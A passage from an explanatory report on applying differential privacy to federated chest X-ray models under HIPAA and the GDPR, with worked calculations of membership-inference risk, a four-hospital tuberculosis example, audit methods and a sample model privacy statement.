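The expert first has to judge who the anticipated recipients are. The company has signed a contract not to share the weights or try to identify patients. HHS lets experts take such agreements into account, but an agreement can't replace the finding that the risk is very small. If the company planned to post the weights on a public website, the expert would have to consider anyone who might download them.

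The expert next considers what outside information the company has. HHS describes three conditions for linking data to a person: the data must distinguish that person, another source must name them, and there must be a way to connect the two. The company stores named X-rays of 50,000 people for other clinics. Using figures on where local patients seek care, the expert estimates that 500 of them were also in the training data. This estimate combines evidence with judgement, and it gives the company a starting belief of 1% that any one of these people was in the training data. A membership attack could connect a named X-ray to that data.

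The company's X-rays probably differ from the ones used in training, because a patient's position changes from one scan to the next. HHS considers such variable information less risky than a birth date, which never changes. The expert still assumes the worst case, in which the company has the exact images the hospitals used and knows every other patient's record.

The third step is mathematics. Let S be the set of models that would raise the company's belief about a particular patient from 1% to more than 50%. By Bayes' rule, every model in S must be more than 99 times as likely with the patient's record as without it, so

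Pr[S | out] ≤ Pr[S | in] / 99

The privacy guarantee gives a second inequality:

Pr[S | in] ≤ e² × Pr[S | out] + 0.00001

Putting the first into the second gives

Pr[S | in] ≤ 0.00001 / (1 − 7.39 / 99) = 0.0000108

For each of the 500 patients, the probability of training a model that makes their presence more likely than not is therefore at most about 1 in 93,000. The probability that this happens to at least one of the 500 is at most 0.0054, or 1 in 185. These bounds use only epsilon and delta, so they hold for any noise distribution.

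The result depends heavily on the expert's earlier estimate. Suppose the company had a list of 20,000 people that included all 10,000 patients, so that its starting belief was 50%. By the same calculation, the probability that its belief about a given patient rises above 90% is at most 0.000056. Across 10,000 patients, the company could identify at most 0.56 people on average with 90% confidence. Epsilon is the same in both cases, but an expert might reasonably approve the first release and refuse the second.

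In the fourth step, the expert runs the best available membership attack on models from several training runs and measures the share of training patients it correctly identifies at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With this epsilon and delta, that share can't be above 0.74% on average. A consistent result of 3% would show an error, perhaps that the software limited the influence of each image instead of each patient. A result of 0.2% would be consistent with the guarantee but wouldn't prove it.

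The expert then has to judge whether the risk is very small. For a rough comparison, HHS's guidance cites the combination of birth year, sex and three-digit ZIP code as data that distinguish few people. That combination is unique for about 0.04% of US residents, or 4 in 10,000, and an attacker would still need a source that names them. The limit of 1 in 93,000 in the first version of the example is far lower, so the expert has good grounds to approve the release. However, the two figures measure different things, and neither is a legal threshold.

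Finally, the expert chooses a time limit, say two years. The regulation doesn't require this, but some experts do it because computers improve and new data sources appear. Faster computers can't weaken the mathematical limit, but the company could acquire another firm's patient records, which would raise its starting beliefs. Once the period ends, an expert should review any later releases to the company, though this doesn't necessarily mean the weights already released have become unsafe.

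Later models also need a review because they use data from some of the same patients. When an expert approves two versions of a dataset, HHS requires the expert to take care that nobody can combine them to identify people, and it accepts a technical proof of this. Composition provides such a proof for models. If the hospitals train a second model on the same patients with the same noise, the expert can assess both models together at an epsilon of about 2.9.

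### Other US rules on de-identified data

Even if the weights meet HIPAA's standard, other US laws may restrict what the hospitals do with them. *Update on HIPAA and Other Health Information Privacy and Security Developments* (Greene and Noonan, 2026) lists several that apply to de-identified health data. A Department of Justice rule from January 2025 forbids selling or licensing such data on more than 10,000 Americans to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or to people connected with them. The rule also requires contractual restrictions in deals with any other foreign person.

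In California, a contract to sell or license de-identified patient information must forbid re-identification and limit further sharing. These rules were written for records, and it isn't obvious whether model weights count as data on 10,000 people. A federation that wants to license its model abroad should get legal advice on this even if its expert has approved the release.

### Updates that contain PHI

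HIPAA allows hospitals to share exact updates under conditions that depend on what the server does. Section 164.502(d), reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, lets a hospital use PHI to create de-identified information or disclose PHI for that purpose, but only to a business associate. If each hospital adds enough noise before it sends anything, it is creating de-identified information itself. If the server adds the noise, its operator must be a business associate, and HHS notes that the contract must authorise the operator to de-identify the data.

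The business associate agreement should also bar the operator from keeping exact updates for its own products. Hospitals would be wise to sign this agreement even under secure aggregation, because the masked messages still carry patient data.

The hospitals also need permission to use the records for training. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) lists creating de-identified information among health care operations, which are routine activities that don't require a patient's authorisation. A hospital could argue that training with enough noise qualifies. The argument is weaker if the finished model doesn't meet the de-identification standard, or if the project's real purpose is research.

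Research that uses PHI normally requires written authorisation from each patient or a waiver from an ethics board or privacy board. To grant a waiver, the board must find that the risk to privacy is minimal and that the researchers couldn't practicably do the work without the waiver or without PHI. Federated learning and differential privacy help with the first finding but not the second, because a hospital that could train equally well on Safe Harbor records has no need for PHI.

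A limited data set is another option for research. The hospital removes names, street addresses, record numbers and other direct identifiers, but it can keep full dates, cities and ZIP codes. The recipient signs a data use agreement promising not to identify or contact patients. If a hospital calculates its updates only from records like these, it can reasonably argue that the updates are also a limited data set and could send them to an independent research server, although they would still be PHI.

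For most of these uses, hospitals must limit PHI to the minimum necessary. The Code of Federal Regulations (2010) requires a hospital to identify which staff or groups of staff need access to PHI. In a federation, this means giving the training software only the fields the model uses and restricting who can read the updates. If the server can work with the sum of the updates, the hospitals will find it hard to justify showing it each one. The minimum-necessary rule doesn't apply to uses a patient has authorised.

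HIPAA's Security Rule covers PHI in electronic form, including updates stored on the server or being sent to it. Hospitals and business associates must analyse the risks, control access and protect data in transit. Greene and Noonan report that OCR finds no adequate risk analysis in most of its investigations of large breaches, and had completed 13 enforcement actions over such failures by May 2026. A hospital that joins a federation should therefore add the aggregation server and its connections to its risk analysis, even if its X-rays never leave the building.

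### Changes to the HIPAA rules

HHS proposed a stricter Security Rule on 6 January 2025 and received more than 4,700 comments, but it hasn't issued a final version. In mid-2026, it moved the proposal from the "final rule stage" to "long term actions" and delayed the expected date from May 2026 to July 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026). The law firm suspects that HHS will adopt only the less controversial parts. Hospitals must still follow the existing rule (Clark Hill, *HHS Moves HIPAA Security Rule Overhaul to Long-Term Agenda*, 2026).

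The existing HIPAA Security Rule lets a hospital use a reasonable alternative to encryption if it documents why. The proposed revision would require hospitals to encrypt data according to "prevailing cryptographic standards". The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM "Authoritative Sources"* (2026) objects that the proposal doesn't name those standards. The change would affect how hospitals send and store model updates, but not how much a finished model reveals about a patient.

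A final rule amending the Privacy Rule came out on 19 November 2026 and takes effect on 19 January 2027. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* describes the rule's purpose as making it easier for patients to get their records and for providers to coordinate care. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) reports that covered entities have 180 days after the rule takes effect to comply, and longer to change some existing business associate agreements. Hospitals now drafting an agreement with a server operator should write it to fit the new rule.

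None of the rules that Inside Privacy (2026) highlights from HHS's agenda for the year is about de-identification or AI models. For now, experts have to assess networks with millions of parameters using guidance from 2012, whose examples are tables of ages, ZIP codes and diagnoses.

### HIPAA and the GDPR compared

The two laws ask similar questions about a trained model, but they differ in whom they consider and what they count as harm.

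| Question | HIPAA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply? | Covered entities and their business associates | Almost any organisation that processes personal data |
| How low must the risk be? | Very small | Insignificant |
| Whose abilities count? | An anticipated recipient's | Those of the organisation holding the data and of anyone else reasonably likely to identify people |
| Is there a fixed list of identifiers to remove? | Yes, under Safe Harbor | No |
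| Who decides? | A qualified expert, or the hospital itself under Safe Harbor | The controller, subject to review by an authority |
| What must an attacker achieve? | Identify a patient | Distinguish a person from others, or draw a specific and meaningful inference about them |
| Can the hospital keep the original records? | Yes, and it can assign codes for re-identifying patients later | Yes under the EDPB's 2026 draft, but the Article 29 Working Party's 2014 opinion treated the data as personal while the originals existed |
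| What does the hospital need before training? | A permitted use, which can include creating de-identified information | A legal basis and an exception for health data |

No official guidance establishes whether HIPAA's "very small" risk is stricter or looser than "insignificant" risk under the GDPR. Which attackers hospitals must consider probably matters more. HIPAA's test for releasing a model to one company doesn't directly cover theft, because a thief isn't an anticipated recipient. The EDPB, however, expects hospitals to consider hacking and accidental disclosure. Epsilon also limits what a thief can learn, so it is more valuable under the GDPR than HIPAA's wording alone would suggest.

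HIPAA and the EDPB's draft also treat the sensitivity of a diagnosis differently. HIPAA's test is about the risk of identifying a patient, which can be the same for a pneumonia model and a model trained only on people with HIV. An expert may still choose a stricter limit for the HIV model, and HHS mentions ways someone could infer sensitive information. Under the EDPB's draft, the test itself includes the effect on the person. The HIV model could therefore meet HIPAA's standard for release to a software company and still contain personal data under the GDPR, because the company might sell the model to an insurer.

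The opposite can happen with a model that is safe but poorly documented. European hospitals can defend its anonymity with any convincing evidence, but a US hospital that can't use Safe Harbor needs a written analysis from a qualified expert, no matter how small the risk of re-identification is.

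## How should hospitals choose and document a budget?

Before hospitals compare values of epsilon, they should decide who will receive the model, what harm to patients they fear and how well the model must perform. Otherwise they may just choose the budget that gives the best accuracy. They can't take a number from European regulators either. Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues (2026) write in *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* that they know of no data protection authority that has set one.

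### Questions for any privacy claim

The NIST guidelines, SP 800-226, help organisations check claims about differential privacy. In the December 2023 draft, Near and colleagues drew the parts of a guarantee as a pyramid, in which each part depends on those below it. Epsilon and the unit of privacy are at the top, the software is in the middle, and access control and data collection are at the bottom. For a federated medical model, the pyramid leads to questions like these:

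- What are epsilon and delta, and do they cover every release from the same records?
- Does the guarantee protect an image, a patient or a hospital?
- Which software adds the noise, and who has checked it?
- Who can see the records or updates before the noise goes in?
- How do the hospitals protect the original records? A breach there would make the guarantee worthless.

In the draft, Near and colleagues also called an epsilon of 1 or less conservative and wrote that it gives strong privacy in most cases. They found the situation less clear above 1, where many organisations use values up to 20, and warned that values near 20 don't always give meaningful privacy. They called the choice of epsilon an open question. An epsilon of 2 is just outside the draft's conservative range.

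NIST withdrew the draft on 6 March 2025, when it published the final guidelines with more precise wording, so hospitals shouldn't cite the draft's ranges as current advice. Gary Howarth, who co-wrote the final version, said in NIST's announcement that "there is no simple answer for how to balance privacy with usefulness".

The final NIST SP 800-226 guidelines recommend protecting all of a user's data as the safest default, according to *Understanding NIST SP 800-226*, a summary by the compliance company Captain Compliance. For a hospital, that means protecting all of a patient's data. The unit of privacy can matter more than epsilon. Facebook published maps of people's movements with an epsilon of 2, according to *A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* (2025), but this covered only one day of a user's data, so by simple addition a user's total could reach 60 in a month.

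For *We Need a Standard*, Dibia, Lu and colleagues (2025) asked specialists in differential privacy which values of epsilon they would recommend. The specialists agreed that the choice depends on context, and the values they called common ranged from 0.001 to 20. Five considered an epsilon of 4 or less common or ideal. Most favoured a guarantee that protects a whole person.

### A consortium of four hospitals

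Suppose four hospitals want to train a model that detects tuberculosis on chest X-rays. A German hospital has 5,000 patients and a Spanish one has 2,000. Two US hospitals have 4,000 and 1,000, for a total of 12,000. About a tenth of the patients had tuberculosis. The hospitals plan to license the weights to a company that will sell the software in Europe and the US. (The clinical figures in this example are invented, but the privacy calculations are real.)

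The hospitals can't withdraw the weights once customers have copies, so they assume that an insurer or employer might obtain the model. Their main fear is that someone could use an applicant's old X-ray to learn that the applicant was examined for tuberculosis, or had it. Membership in the training data doesn't by itself reveal a diagnosis, because the hospitals train on patients with and without the disease.

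The hospitals make the patient the unit of privacy, so each hospital links all of a patient's images and clips their combined gradient. Under secure aggregation, each hospital adds only part of the noise, so the smallest one doesn't have to add all the noise needed to protect its 1,000 patients. A German research institute runs the server. Few patients probably have records at two of these hospitals, but those who do get weaker protection.

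### From tolerable risk to epsilon

A panel of patients, doctors and privacy officers sets the limit on risk. It decides that an attacker who wrongly flags 1% of people outside the training data may correctly flag at most 5% of the patients in it. The limit covers every model that the consortium trains on the same patients. For Gaussian noise, this gives

μ = Φ⁻¹(0.05) − Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −1.645 + 2.326 = 0.68

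The hospitals choose a delta of 0.00001, about one-eighth of 1/n, where n is the number of patients. At that delta, a μ of 0.68 corresponds to an epsilon of 2.8.

The panel should see what this limit permits in practice. If an insurer holds X-rays of people who each have a 10% chance of being in the data, up to 36% of the X-rays it flags as being in the data could be flagged correctly. Someone who knows that a patient was in the data, and thinks there is a 50% chance the patient has tuberculosis, could guess the diagnosis correctly up to 75% of the time instead of 50%. If the panel finds either figure too high, it should lower the limit before anyone knows how much that would reduce accuracy.

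The hospitals expect to retrain the model once. They give the first model a μ of 0.5, or an epsilon of 2, which leaves √(0.68² − 0.5²) = 0.46, or an epsilon of about 1.8, for the second. Patients who join only for the second model will start with their full budget, but the original 12,000 will have almost nothing left after it is trained.

### Minimum performance and device law

The doctors set the minimum performance before training starts. They fix specificity at 80%, so the model clears 80% of patients without tuberculosis. At that setting, it must find at least 87% of tuberculosis cases overall and at least 82% at each hospital. The minimum for each hospital prevents good results at the German hospital from hiding poor ones at the smallest US hospital.

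Accuracy lost to noise also matters to regulators, because diagnostic software usually counts as a medical device. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires manufacturers to have clinical evidence that their software performs as intended. Hospitals that build a device only for their own use are exempt from much of the regulation but must still meet its relevant safety and performance requirements.

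Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, including many AI medical devices, to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The instructions for use must state the accuracy. The article also covers attacks on confidentiality, so adding noise for differential privacy can help a manufacturer protect against those attacks but make the accuracy requirement harder to meet. These duties were originally due to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 August 2028 at the latest. The resulting amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, was published on 24 July 2026, and manufacturers can find the current date in the amended Act.

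In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many such devices before sale. Depending on the route, the manufacturer must show that the device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market or provide reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. The FDA can also approve a plan for later changes, such as retraining, along with the tests that each change must pass. The consortium should make sure that any such plan fits its privacy budget, which might allow only one more model even if the plan permits retraining every year.

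### Trial runs on public images

The hospitals then test several budgets on a public collection of chest X-rays. They select X-rays from 12,000 people and divide the people into groups of 5,000, 2,000, 4,000 and 1,000 to match the real federation. The engineers can try as many learning rates and clipping norms as they like without using any of the patients' privacy budget. Artificial records could serve the same purpose, but they may be easier or harder for a model than real ones.

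For a privacy budget of epsilon 2, training runs for 400 steps with a noise multiplier of 2.4, and each person has a 5% chance of being included in each step. A Rényi accountant gives an epsilon of 1.95 for these settings. Suppose the trials have the following results.

| Epsilon for one model | Cases found overall | Cases found at the worst site |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | 93% | 90% |
| 4 | 91% | 87% |
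| 2 | 89% | 84% |
| 1 | 84% | 76% |
| Minimum required | 87% | 82% |

An epsilon of 4 would exceed the limit for all models combined, and an epsilon of 1 would fail both clinical requirements. The hospitals choose 2, which passes with two points to spare. That margin matters because public images may be cleaner than those from the hospitals' own scanners.

The hospitals fix all the settings, train once on their own patients, and then test the model on patients they kept out of the training. If the smallest hospital has only 50 tuberculosis cases for this test, a result of 84% could be off by about 10 points either way, so it should collect more cases before relying on the figure. If the model fails, the hospitals can make a second attempt with the privacy budget they reserved for retraining, but then they can't update the model later with the same patients.

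### When no budget meets both limits

Suppose instead that the model found only 80% of cases at an epsilon of 2 and needed an epsilon of 8 to find 87%. The hospitals shouldn't relax either limit just because the results were disappointing. They have four better choices.

Hospitals can recruit more patients. Going from 12,000 to 24,000, with the same batch size and number of steps, would reduce the noise needed for an epsilon of 2 by about 43%, according to the Gaussian approximation. The model would also have more cases to learn from, though finding them could take years if tuberculosis is rare in the area.

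A simpler model may also work. The hospitals could start from a network pretrained on other chest X-rays, train only its last layer and test the result on the public images.

Restricting access doesn't change epsilon, but it can reduce the risk that remains at a given epsilon. The company could keep the weights on its own server and let customers send X-rays for analysis. Brännvall and colleagues point out that the operator of such a service can limit who sends queries and how much each answer contains, and can withdraw the model if attacks improve. But some attacks work even when the service returns only a label, such as "tuberculosis" or "no tuberculosis", and an attacker can get around a limit on queries by using many accounts. The panel would have to reassess the risk for these recipients. It could reasonably accept a higher epsilon, but it shouldn't assume that the server will never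 leak.

If none of this is enough, the hospitals shouldn't release the model. They could still use it internally if it is accurate enough and the law allows it, or continue diagnosing tuberculosis without it.

### Checking the software and the model

An audit on public images can test the software without using any of the patients' privacy budget. The auditor prepares 2,000 artificial X-rays, called canaries, adds a random half of them to the public training set and trains a model with the same code as the hospitals. The auditor then uses an attack to guess which canaries were included. With the settings for an epsilon of 2, an attack that wrongly flags 10 of the 1,000 excluded canaries should correctly flag no more than about 34 of the 1,000 included ones. If it correctly flagged 200, the software would probably have a serious fault, such as adding too little noise.

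A low count may only mean that the attack was weak, so Brännvall and colleagues want testers to validate each attack first on cases where they know how much information leaks. This shows the smallest leak the test can detect, whether its estimates tend to be too high or too low, and how uncertain they are. In one of their examples, a test wrongly flags one record in a thousand. Among 1,000 training records it would flag about one by chance, so it could miss a leak that affects several people.

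The hospitals should also test the finished model with privacy attacks before they delete any training data, because afterwards nobody can repeat a comparison with and without a particular patient's record. Someone who doesn't decide on the release should run these tests, following a plan agreed in advance. The privacy guarantee given by epsilon doesn't cover the results of tests on real patients, because the tester uses the list of who was in the training data. The hospitals should therefore show the detailed results only to auditors and authorities.

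### Records and retraining

The budget is only reliable if the hospitals know how much of it they have already used. Gorkhali and Shrestha recommend that the record for every round include the model version, participating sites, software version, training and privacy settings, and each site's results. The consortium should add a running total of μ for each group of patients. If one hospital drops out halfway through, the others can use the record to recalculate epsilon for the remaining steps.

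Gorkhali and Shrestha also recommend releasing a new model to a few sites first and going back to the old one if performance drops. Going back wouldn't restore the privacy budget used to train the new one, so the hospitals should find as many problems as they can in the trial on public images before they train on patient records.

Hospitals should also decide in advance what would justify retraining. A new type of scanner that causes the model to miss cases is a good reason, but a yearly schedule may not be.

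### A model privacy statement

Hospitals can use a short statement to tell customers, patients and authorities what the guarantee covers. *Differential Privacy Deployment Facts*, a sample label for differentially private systems, uses an example epsilon of 2 and lists the remaining budget. For the tuberculosis model, the statement could read as follows.

- Unit of privacy: one patient, including all of that patient's images at one hospital.
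- Epsilon and delta: 1.95 and 0.00001 for adding or removing one patient.
- Accountant: Rényi, with a noise multiplier of 2.4 and 400 steps.
- Sampling: Poisson, with a 5% chance for each patient at each step.
- Releases: the first of two planned models. The limit for both together is an epsilon of 2.8 at the same delta.
- Trusted parties: the patient's own hospital, and the other hospitals not to combine their knowledge of the noise. Against any one of the other hospitals, epsilon is about 2.3.
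- Tests: a canary audit of the software on public images, and membership attacks on the final model by an independent tester.
- Not covered: images used for pretraining, patients used only for testing, and the combined records of patients treated at several hospitals.

The hospitals could bring epsilon back from 2.3 to 1.95 by adding 15% more noise to offset the share that each one can subtract, if the model can still meet its clinical requirements.

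The statement includes the noise multiplier, sampling rate and number of steps so that readers can check epsilon themselves.

The statement alone wouldn't satisfy a European authority. Paragraph 58 of Opinion 28/2024 lists what authorities should ideally find in the documents supporting a claim that a model is anonymous. The table compares the statement with that list.

| Documents listed by the EDPB | What the statement gives | What the hospitals need to add |
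|---|---|---|
| Information on the impact assessment | Nothing | The assessment, including the risk of missed cases |
| Advice from the data protection officer | Nothing | Each hospital's advice, if it has or should have an officer |
| Design measures, with the threats and risks behind them | Unit, sampling and trusted parties | The attackers considered, and the measures for each source of data |
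| Measures throughout the model's life | Planned releases | Access controls, records of each round and plans for retraining |
| Evidence of resistance to attacks | Epsilon, delta and types of test | Who ran the tests, when and how, with the results |
| Documents for organisations that use the model and for patients | The statement itself | An explanation of the remaining risk in plain language |

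The EDPB also lists the ratio of training data to model parameters as part of the evidence on attacks. If the tuberculosis model has seven million trained parameters, it has nearly 600 per patient. That would be a warning sign in a model trained without noise, because a large network can memorise individual images. Epsilon does not depend on this ratio if the noise is valid, and the hospitals should explain this in the file.

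The list does not cover what a test report should contain. Brännvall and colleagues would include the uncertainty of the result, the attacker that the test assumes, evidence that the test works, and separate results for the most vulnerable records. The report should also list the events that would require a new assessment. Findata, the Finnish authority for reusing health data, already asks applicants to complete a questionnaire on how they built a model before the model may leave a secure environment.

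The US hospitals can give the same file to the expert who assesses the model under HIPAA. The consortium could also publish its statement in a public registry to help other hospitals find comparable cases. *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Altman, Ayalde and colleagues, 2025) describes one that has more than 30 entries and that NIST proposes to host.

Incomplete records can put a hospital in breach of the GDPR. If a data protection authority can't confirm from the documents and its other checks that the measures to anonymize a model were effective, it can find that the hospital has failed in its duty to demonstrate compliance.
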